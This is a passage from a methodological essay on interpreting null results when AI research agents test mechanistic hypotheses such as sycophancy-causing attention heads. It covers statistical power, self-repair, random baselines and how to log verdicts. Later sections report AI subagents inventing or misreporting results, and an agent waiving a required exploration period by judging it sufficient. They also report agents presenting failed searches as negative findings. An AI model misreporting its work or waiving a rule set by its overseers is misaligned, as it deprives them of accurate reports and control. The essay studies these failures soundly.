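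To check that the top eight heads did the repairing, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight at their normal outputs so they could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The method is weaker outside this familiar case. In 12 further tests, its ranking agreed with measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. An agent should therefore treat the ranked heads as candidates to test.

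In the running example, the agent could use CoAx to choose suspected backup heads, then switch them off together with the original heads in new conversations. For comparison, it would switch off the suspected backups alone, and the original heads with the same number of random heads. If only the combination of original heads and suspected backups lowers the rate by 10 points or more, the first null result does not refute the hypothesis. If that combination has no effect, the agent has found no support for the explanation that these backups hid the original heads' effect.

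### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts of a model were already responding to the removed signal, and that ablation only changes how much of it they receive. In their view, backups do not switch on when something breaks.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and matched each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activity of these neurons by degrees, on a scale they call the dose, λ. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the matching statement, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line:

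> E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which pushes against the signal in the intact model and pushes less as the signal weakens. If γ is positive, the component passes the signal on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after a loss would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

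On this account, an ordinary ablation applies a dose that the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to 4 for both statements removes the difference. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one, so it pushes both verdicts towards "false". The model may then get more true statements wrong and more false ones right. If these changes cancel, accuracy stays the same, and an agent could wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

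Other experiments partly support this account. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backup heads were already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could reach followed the straight line, all of them counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed one by one from Pythia-410M, heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

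The same work found backup heads that responded when the researchers removed the retrieval heads, but not when they cut only the direct connection between the two. A direct link between two components therefore can't explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single kind of verdict and chose components whose weights already linked them to words about truth or falsehood. Their account probably covers much of what looks like self-repair, but it is too early to extend it to all cases.

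The agent should follow up a null result differently under the two accounts. If dormant backups take over, it should look for heads that have become more important and remove them too. If components that counteracted the original heads now do so less, it should vary the strength of the intervention and check whether later components shift in proportion, even while the sycophancy rate stays at 60%. On either account, an unchanged rate doesn't show that the original heads did nothing.

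The agent also has to state its hypothesis precisely. If the model agrees with the user just as often without these heads, then the hypothesis that it needs them in order to agree is false, but the heads may still carry the user's opinion in the intact model. An engineer who hopes to stop sycophancy by switching off the heads can treat this null result as decisive, whatever its cause.

### Tests of six published circuits

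In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a circuit into formal tests. They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small models and four that researchers had found in trained models: the GPT-2 name mechanism, a circuit that picks a later year than the one in the prompt, an induction circuit, and a circuit for Python documentation.

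| Test | Claim under test | Comparison | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of inputs | The full model on the same inputs | The two built-in circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the score of what remains is unrelated to the full model's score | The same scores, paired at random | Built-in, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant ones | Connections on random paths added to the circuit | Built-in, induction, Python |

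The name and year circuits failed all three tests but did much better when Shi and colleagues compared them with 100 random circuits. Both reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and Python circuits beat random circuits with 30%. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing equally large random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. This held for all but the Python circuit when the random circuits could also include parts of the circuit being tested.

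Failing an idealised test refutes only the idealised claim. The independence test sets no minimum effect size, so with enough data a circuit will fail it if the rest of the model retains a trace of the ability, which self-repair can produce. A circuit with unnecessary connections fails the minimality test even if it also has the necessary ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the year circuit's connections, and a fifth of the name circuit's, with little effect on how well each reproduced the model.

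The type of ablation also affected the comparisons with random circuits. When the replacements came from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did less harm on the name and year tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it.

Passing these tests is weak evidence too. A circuit passes when the test does not reject the hypothesis that the circuit meets the ideal, which could happen because the test had little power. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a faulty circuit. The Python circuit passed the minimality test even though they could remove some of its connections without affecting its performance.

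### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested, it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Probes, circuit searches and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of such networks.

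The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

> p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

In one experiment, researchers used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. The probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Even a random network passes on information about the words in a review, and a probe can use that to guess the sentiment. The trained model may still represent sentiment, but the probes' success is no evidence that it does.

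Probes can beat the baseline. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on random versions of those layers.

These artefacts can also lead the agent to keep a false hypothesis open. After a null result, the probe that checks whether the user's opinion still gets through may be detecting only words that any network would pass along. The agent could then wrongly conclude that its ablation was incomplete.

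Ablation also needs a random baseline, because any large enough disturbance can do damage. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed blocks one at a time from an image-recognition model, which lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. A scrambled disturbance of the same size in the same place did almost exactly as much damage. In another image model, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than scrambled ones, so the comparison can detect a difference.

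Huang removed the five most important heads for the copying task in GPT-2 small and compared the effect with that of removing 1,000 random sets of five. Removing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41, compared with 0.03 for the average random set. But it also affected arithmetic, and the extra effect on copying over arithmetic was not significantly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat). The experiment shows that the heads matter for copying, but not that they are specific to it.

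*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar gap for features, the simpler components into which researchers decompose a model's activity. The researchers labelled each feature with the next word it was most strongly associated with. This method rejected all 16 artificial features used as controls. But removing a genuine feature specifically harmed the prediction of its word in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. The other 55% of labels are unsupported but not refuted, because removing the features may have been too insensitive a test to detect their effects.

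A method can also find too many explanations in a network that does perform the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest does not rule either out. Removing either part alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the output whenever X is 1.

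Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 also changes the output, so switching a part on can reveal a role that switching it off would miss. An agent can do this by copying the heads' activity between conversations, as in the earlier example of a revised hypothesis. But activity copied from any other conversation might disturb the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) controls for this by copying from two sources with different cues and separating the effect that depends on the cue from the effect common to both sources.

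### Which check clears which assumption

An agent that follows Mayo's rule can use known faults like these, or software that generates rival explanations of a failure, to list the assumptions it needs to rule out as causes.

| Assumption | Likely error if it is false | Check that clears it | Verdict if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code switches off the intended heads | Either error | Read the heads' outputs before the layer mixes them | Discard the result, repair the code and start again |
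| The conversations and the scoring can reveal an effect | False refutation | Positive control: ablate heads whose effect is already known | Inconclusive; change the conversations or the score |
| The ablation removes the opinion signal and little else | Either error | Random baseline: ablate equally many other heads in the same layers, and measure accuracy without pressure from a user | Inconclusive; general damage may be hiding or imitating the effect |
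| The result does not depend on what replaces the heads' output | Either error | Second kind of ablation, such as resample after zero | Inconclusive; log both results |
| The set of heads is complete, and nothing takes over | False refutation | Joint ablation with suspected backups, compared with the suspects alone and with random additions | Not refuted; add the backups to the hypothesis and test it on new conversations |
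| A probe detects more than any network would pass along | Either error | Random baseline: train the same probe on randomised copies of the model | Ignore the probe; inconclusive if the verdict depends on it |

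## What null results from weak experiments can show

Even when the agent has verified every auxiliary assumption, a null result from a small experiment can be weak evidence. How much it should lower the agent's confidence in the hypothesis depends on the experiment's statistical power.

### The weight of one null result

A null result has a probability of 1 − power if the hypothesis is true, and of 1 − alpha if the heads are irrelevant. By Bayes's theorem, the agent multiplies its odds on the hypothesis by the ratio of the two:

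> Weight of a null result = (1 − power) / (1 − alpha)

A weight of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a weight close to 0 nearly rules the hypothesis out. If a bug leaves the heads on, the experiment's power is no higher than alpha, so the weight is 1 and the null result is not evidence against the hypothesis.

Suppose the agent predicts a fall from 60% to 40% and uses a one-sided test with an alpha of 2.5%. With 25 conversations per condition, the power is about 0.29, so the probability of a null result is 0.71 if the prediction is correct and 0.975 if there is no effect. The weight of the null result is the ratio of these probabilities, 0.73. With 97 conversations per condition, the power is 0.80 and the weight is 0.21, which is stronger evidence against the prediction.

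The weights of independent null results multiply. If the agent starts by giving the hypothesis a probability of 0.5, three null results from the smaller experiment lower it to about 0.28, while three from the larger one lower it to less than 0.01. To get below 0.05, the agent would need ten null results from the smaller experiment (500 conversations in total) or two from the larger one (388).

Counting verdicts also wastes data. If the agent had planned to analyse the 500 conversations together, its power would have been above 99%. A single null result would then have a weight of about 0.005, compared with 0.04 for the ten separate null results combined.

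The formula measures how strongly a null result counts as evidence when the agent knows only that the result was null. The full data can still support the hypothesis. With 25 conversations per condition, a fall has to reach about 28 points to be significant, so the agent would get a null result even if it saw exactly the 20-point fall it had predicted. In that case, 15 answers would agree with the heads on and ten with them off, which is at least 2.7 times as probable if the true rates are 60% and 40% as if they are equal. An agent that treats every null result as a refutation would therefore reject its hypothesis even though the data support it.

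### When all the experiments share an assumption

Multiplying the weights is correct only if the experiments are independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on one unchecked assumption, such as that the code switches off the right heads, and that this has a 0.7 chance of holding. If it fails, every experiment behaves as though the heads were irrelevant. The probability of n null results is then

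> If the hypothesis is true: 0.7 × (1 − power)ⁿ + 0.3 × (1 − alpha)ⁿ
>
> If the heads are irrelevant: (1 − alpha)ⁿ

Dividing the first by the second gives the combined weight, where w is the weight of one null result when the assumption holds:

> Combined weight = 0.7 × wⁿ + 0.3

As null results accumulate, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the 0.3 remains. An agent that starts with even odds can never get below odds of 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Strevens's formula gives the same lower limit.

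| Null results | Power 0.29, independent | Power 0.29, shared assumption | Power 0.80, independent | Power 0.80, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.009 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.23 |

Rerunning the same code on new conversations increases n but does not change the 0.3. The agent can lower the floor by checking the assumption. If the positive control described earlier succeeds, the floor drops to 0.08. If a second control of the same quality, with independent errors, also succeeds, the floor drops to 0.02.

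The agent can also use a test that does not share the assumption. For example, it might copy the heads' activity between conversations, using separately written code with its own 0.7 chance of being sound. Unlimited null results from both methods would then multiply the odds by 0.3 × 0.3, so the hypothesis's probability could fall no lower than about 0.08. This floor rises to about 0.13 if both methods use the same scoring program, which has a 0.9 chance of working, and each method's overall chance of being sound is still 0.7.

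Comparisons of training methods have a similar limit. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that if a shared test set happens to favour one method, more training runs cannot remove the resulting error. The variation between runs does not reveal it either. Fresh test items may expose it, but if the whole benchmark is unrepresentative, researchers need other benchmarks.

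### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test applies the reversed test described earlier in both directions. With a margin of 10 points, the agent runs two one-sided tests, one against a fall of 10 points or more and one against a rise that large. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it may conclude that the difference lies within the margin. It will reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, because that interval leaves out 5% on each side.

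In the earlier experiment with 500 conversations per condition, the rate fell from 60% to 58%. The 90% interval for the fall runs from −3 to 7 points, so the agent can declare equivalence. With 25 conversations per condition, the agent could not declare equivalence even if the observed rate were exactly 60% in both conditions, because the interval would run from −23 to 23 points.

To refute its prediction, the agent needs only the first of the two tests, which rules out a 10-point fall, because a rise in sycophancy would also contradict the prediction. If the heads are irrelevant, this test needs about 300 conversations per condition for 80% power, compared with about 410 for both tests. If the true fall is 5 points, it needs about 1,200. The experiment with 97 conversations per condition, which had 80% power to detect a 20-point fall, would rule out a 10-point fall only about 41% of the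 time, even if the heads are irrelevant.

Knopov and Shvai applied equivalence testing to two ways of training an image model, with an equivalence margin of 0.01. They measured how often a model rates an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. Two runs of each method gave averages of 0.702 and 0.708, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, well beyond the margin. In simulations based on the variation between these runs, the test found equivalence in only about 3% of experiments this size, even when the methods were identical. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method if the methods are identical, and about 42 if the true difference equals the observed one. These counts are rough, because two runs per method give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

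Larger experiments can settle such questions. With ten matched pairs of runs, Knopov and Shvai showed that two training algorithms for a small image classifier differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy. They also compared two learning rates for a language model using 25 pairs. On one task the difference was 0.40 points (90% interval, 0.28 to 0.52). The interval excluded zero and lay within a one-point margin, so the difference was real but too small to matter by that standard. On another task the difference was 0.84 points (0.67 to 1.01), and the result was inconclusive because the interval extended 0.01 points past the margin.

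The verdict therefore depends on the margin, which the agent has to justify. Knopov and Shvai define it as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their first case, the newer training method was harder to implement, and a gain below 0.01 would not have justified the extra work. They acknowledge that the margin in the original study was chosen only at the analysis stage, so they treat the case as an illustration.

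An agent can also base the minimum effect on how its result will be used. If engineers would switch off the heads only to reduce sycophancy by at least 10 points, 10 points is a sensible minimum. If nobody plans to use the result, the minimum should follow from the wording of the hypothesis. "These heads cause most of the sycophancy" implies a much larger fall than "these heads contribute to it". The agent should also allow for self-repair, which may reduce the effect of an ablation.

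The agent should judge a null result against the effect the hypothesis predicts, not the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect. With 25 conversations per condition, an effect must be nearly 40 percentage points for the experiment to have 80% power to detect it. Ruling out a 40-point fall would be no evidence against a hypothesis that predicts a 20-point fall.

### How noisy machine-learning experiments are

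Recent experiments in machine learning often have too little power for their null results to carry much weight. For example, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a training method with four rivals using five random seeds and found no significant difference in one noisy test environment. With fifteen seeds, the method was significantly better than every rival (p < 0.002). Simulations suggested that the power to detect a 1.5-fold difference was only 0.33 with five seeds, compared with 0.84 with fifteen. At an alpha of 5%, the first null result would have had a weight of about 0.7.

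The largest study of the problem, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), reports 1,030 independent runs using six models and seven methods for improving an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, stored notes or surrounding code. It also collects 171 results from nine papers, in which the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power takes about 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. None of the 171 results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, the noisiest of the four benchmarks, the paper's formula implies that one run per method has about 8% power to detect a 3.4-point difference, so a null result there has a weight of about 0.94.

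More test questions do not always help, because some of the noise comes from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and the scores varied about twice as much as the usual 3.4-point sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark. An agent that ablates heads in one fixed model avoids this source of noise, so extra conversations increase its statistical power. To make a claim about every model trained in a certain way, it has to train several.

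Stable totals can also hide noise. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) ran the same robot agent three times on 51 tasks, and it completed 30, 30 and 31 of them. Yet 20 of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The paper estimated that, with 80% power, a single run on 33 tasks could detect only gains of about 25 points or more, and three runs could detect gains of about 14 or more.

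*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing a sample size by running a pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the noise, then comparing the noise with the smallest improvement that matters. Yang, Ham and Jasin explain in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) that a pilot is more likely to underestimate the variance than to overestimate it. Knopov and Shvai measured the resulting loss of power on 1,000 trained networks. Experiments planned for 80% power from five pilot runs per method achieved only 60% to 66%. Planning from a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

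Agents that design their own experiments have the same problems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* calls underpowered protocols and single seeds widespread in their studies, though it does not count them. Only 38% of the 24 systems it examined release the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their main weakness was experimental rigour. An agent's null result can also be too narrow to support the conclusion drawn from it. One criticism in the reviews collected by *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) was that an agent had drawn a general negative conclusion from "a null over six hand-designed statistics".

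Some agents do account for noise, but mainly to avoid false support. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that accepts a change at once if the gain exceeds twice the standard deviation between runs. A smaller gain has to survive a second seed, and if it doesn't, the team logs the change as a "near-miss". If a change shows no gain after one run, the team rejects it without counting it as a near-miss. A change that truly improves the score by one standard deviation would be rejected this way 16% of the time, or 24% if the score to beat also came from a single run. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), only three of the 46 iterations that an automated researcher discarded were deliberate repeats to measure seed noise.

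*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a better rule. Its agent measures noise by running an unchanged baseline with several seeds. It then labels any single-seed change smaller than that noise "within noise", whether the score rose or fell, so a slightly worse score does not count as a failure.

### What a weak screen loses

Weak experiments do more damage when an agent tests many hypotheses. Suppose 20 of 200 hypotheses are true, and the agent tests each one once and drops it if the result is null. If each test has a power of 0.29, the agent will wrongly drop about 14 of the 20 true hypotheses. At a power of 0.80, it would drop about four.

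A reader who checked the log for mistakes might not notice, because the agent would also drop about 175 false hypotheses, and only 7.5% of the dropped entries would be true. But 10% of the hypotheses were true to begin with, so the label "refuted" would have lowered the chance that an entry is true by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Whether cheap screening justifies weak experiments

Many researchers would accept these losses because weak experiments use few resources and leave more for other ideas. Schmit, Shah and Johari (2018), in *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-rich Regime*, prove a strong version of this argument. They assume an endless supply of possible experiments and look for the policy that finds one good effect with the fewest observations. The best policy drops an experiment as soon as its early results look mediocre, and never returns to it. They describe a "paradox of power",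 in which high-power tests can slow discovery.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from product tests at Netflix. If the number of available users is the only limit on testing, the company should run far more tests with fewer users in each, and adopt changes at p-values closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. A 0.05 threshold makes sense only if a change is expensive to implement or if losses matter much more than gains (about 60 times more in one programme).

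The 200 hypotheses show what is right about this argument. With about 10,000 conversations, the agent can test all of them weakly or about a quarter of them well:

| Plan | Conversations | True, supported | True, dropped | True, untested | False, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, 25 per condition | 10,000 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 51 chosen at random, 97 per condition | 9,900 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
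| All 200, 97 per condition | 38,800 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Loose screen of all 200, then 97 per condition for survivors | 19,800 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

For the same budget, weak tests find more true hypotheses than thorough ones, but they also support more false ones. The last plan does better by screening first and then retesting. It screens with 25 conversations per condition but sets alpha at 20%, which raises the power to about 0.72. It then uses new conversations to test the roughly 50 hypotheses that pass. This finds nearly three quarters as many true hypotheses as the thorough plan, with about half the budget.

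A screen must still have some power to tell better candidates from worse ones. Zeng and colleagues created pools of 100 written skills for an agent and checked whether one test run could identify the better ones. In one pool, the best skill had a success rate of 57.5%, compared with an average of 49.2%, so some skills were better than others. In the other pool, choosing between two skills by their score in one run picked the better one only 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance, so screening this way would save nothing.

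The mathematical case for never returning to a dropped hypothesis also relies on conditions that mechanistic hypotheses rarely meet. Schmit and colleagues assume that hypotheses are independent, equally promising at the start and unlimited in number, so a new one is always at least as good as one the agent has dropped. But there may be only a handful of plausible explanations for what a set of attention heads does. If the agent drops the true one and never returns to it, all its later experiments will test false ones.

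Yang and colleagues consider a fixed list, where missing an effect during screening is especially harmful. They divide the sample so that every experiment has the same chance of missing its effect, so an effect half as large gets four times as many observations. Suppose the agent has 1,000 conversations to test two hypotheses, one predicting a 20-point fall and the other a 10-point fall. With an equal split, the two tests have power of over 99% and about 61%. With 200 conversations for the first and 800 for the second, both have power of about 81%.

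Even when weak screening is the best use of a budget, a failed screen justifies only moving on to another hypothesis. In Schmit and colleagues' model, "rejecting" an experiment means stopping data collection on it, and in the Netflix model a discarded idea yields no return. Neither model accounts for the harm of telling others that the idea is false. An agent that screens weakly should therefore record the hypotheses that fail as "set aside", as it would after stopping an experiment because conditional power is low. The 14 true hypotheses in the first plan then remain as open as the 15 that the second plan never tested.

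The robot agent's developers adopt a new version if it completes at least three more validation episodes than the current one, with no increase in unsafe episodes. A version with no real advantage would meet the first condition about 28% of the time. They accept this because they use the rule only to decide which version to keep, and they base every claim about improvement on a separate set of tasks.

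The research system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) carries unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations from one batch of experiments to the next. When a hypothesis is dropped at screening, the log entry should include the observed effect with its interval, the experiment's power to detect the smallest effect of interest, and any unchecked assumptions. A later agent can then pool the data with its own and judge whether repeating the experiment would help, or whether the remaining doubt comes from an assumption that every repeat would share.

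## Whether agents can be left to apply the rule themselves

A log entry that gives the effect, the power and the unchecked assumptions helps later agents only if it is accurate. The agent that ran the experiment could write the entry and decide the verdict by its own judgement, or a separate program could calculate the verdict from the data and reject any entry that lacks the required checks.

### The case for trusting the agent

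Rigid rules work badly when something happens that their author did not foresee, which is common in research. In the weak-to-strong project, agents got worse results when Wen and colleagues prescribed the order of their work. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests that agents don't need human direction either. It compared 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own. Agents in both groups were about equally good at training misbehaviour out of small models. The agents' best methods also beat the best of the researchers' ideas, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs after seeing a result.

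Agents can be careful with facts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes experiments in which subagents invented or misreported results five times. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The researchers found no sign that it hid or distorted data to reach a more attractive conclusion.

In both Anthropic projects, however, a separate server scored every method, so an agent's poor judgement could not make a bad method score well. There is no such score to correct an agent's wrong verdict on a mechanistic hypothesis.

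### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agent's written record (its trace) as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and marked the connections between them. On 25 traces that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time.

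In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but never designed a test for it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

These percentages are shares of all the sampled traces. Some agents probably never met any contrary evidence, so those that did must have revised their beliefs more than 26% of the time. Ignoring a result can also be harmless, and agents did it most often (82%) in routine tasks with a known procedure. They did it least often in tasks that required them to test hypotheses, but the rate there was still 60%, which is poor for work where refutation matters.

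Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds, the software that formats a model's prompts and runs its tools, cannot repair these failures. In their statistical analysis of task success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. But the two scaffolds they compared differ mainly in how the agent writes its tool calls. Neither makes the agent state a prediction or blocks a hasty verdict, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about what an enforced rule could achieve. Their test of giving agents steps from a successful run is more relevant. In the harder tasks, the early steps did not help, and scores improved only when agents received nearly the whole run.

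Traces from real research problems can reveal neglected evidence, but they rarely show where the reasoning went wrong. To find out, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, 2026) built artificial organisms whose workings they knew completely. Each has 20 genes, three external signals, three observable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can run up to 31 experiments that raise, lower or block gene activity. It must then name the fault before proposing a repair.

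All seven models were better at repair than at diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored only 55% and 35% on diagnosis, respectively. GPT-5.1 scored 40% on repair and 15% on diagnosis. A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another. Similarly, switching off a set of attention heads may lower sycophancy even if the sycophancy starts somewhere else.

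The agents usually had the evidence they needed. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of 60 organisms across three sets. Gogleva and colleagues examined 43 organisms in which another fault also fitted the first observations but an experiment could rule it out. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested the gene G008 in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, but after running more experiments the agent still named G008 as the fault.

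Agents that pushed the faulty component in both directions were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that pushed it in only one. This may just be because agents test a cause more fully once they suspect it. Still, an agent that studies attention heads could easily amplify their output as well as remove it.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the same records of past experiments, with varying amounts of help:

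| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The same, but with a result too noisy to separate the faults | 30–53% |
| A full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| A full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| A full record only | 37–77% |

When the results were noisy, the right answer was "undetermined", but the models usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the measurement. When they had a working hypothesis to defend, they abandoned it because of such a result in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. Like HyVE, these models sometimes treated an ambiguous result as a refutation, but they did so without being instructed to.

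### When the data contradict what the model knows

Agents also neglect evidence when they think they already know the answer. In October 2026, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and edited the data behind each one. One version lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and another contained evidence for a different answer. To earn what they call evidence-grounded accuracy, an agent had to do three things:

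- answer correctly on the original data;
- change its answer, or report the problem, when the evidence was missing;
- give the new answer when the evidence was reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
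| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy and 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy. In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells. It noticed that the data did not include PECAM1, but answered PECAM1 anyway.

The format of the test explains part of the gap. The questions offered a fixed set of answers, so an agent without evidence for the right one could still reach it by ruling out the others. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents whose evidence had been removed gave the old answer less than half as often. The option did not help when the evidence was reversed, since the data still supported an answer.

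Most of the agents that ignored reversed evidence never mentioned that it conflicted with established biology. A Bayesian could still defend some of them, since a scientist should suspect data that contradict well-established biology. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the Claude agents followed the reversed evidence 93% of the time instead of 58%. They could already analyse the data, but their prior knowledge had apparently stopped them from following it.

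The risk for a mechanistic hypothesis therefore depends on how much the agent has read about it. No textbook explains what each head in a newly trained model does, so the agent is in much the same position as with the coded genes. But an agent that has read about sycophancy heads in Llama models may expect them in every model and so discount a null result.

Adding a second model as a judge does not necessarily solve the problem, because its grades depend on what it is told to assess. Zhang and Li had language models grade the agents' work against the original answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 scored a run that followed the reversed evidence higher than one that ignored it only about 12% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so 10% of the time. Both figures rose above 70% when the judges were told to grade whether the answer followed from the data.

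### Giving up too early

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents made the opposite mistake and dropped good ideas too quickly. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its earlier data. The papers' authors graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both.

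The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data, and gave them up when the tests failed. They also started with their most ambitious ideas, so they ended up with their weakest. The agent with the second question considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then concluded, as mentioned earlier, that no such detector could exist.

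The researchers had seen agents stop exploring too early in trial runs, so they required each agent to explore for 48 hours before it started writing its paper. This rule was supposed to replace the agents' own judgement of when they had explored enough, but a subagent could waive it by rating the exploration as sufficient, so the decision was still left to agents. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

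Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money was not the cause. When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and again ran underpowered experiments. The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders knew an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a negative finding.

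An instruction to be more sceptical might help an agent that clings to its hypothesis, but it could make an agent that relies on weak tests refute true hypotheses even more often. The instruction has to specify what evidence justifies a refutation, and the agent has to follow it.

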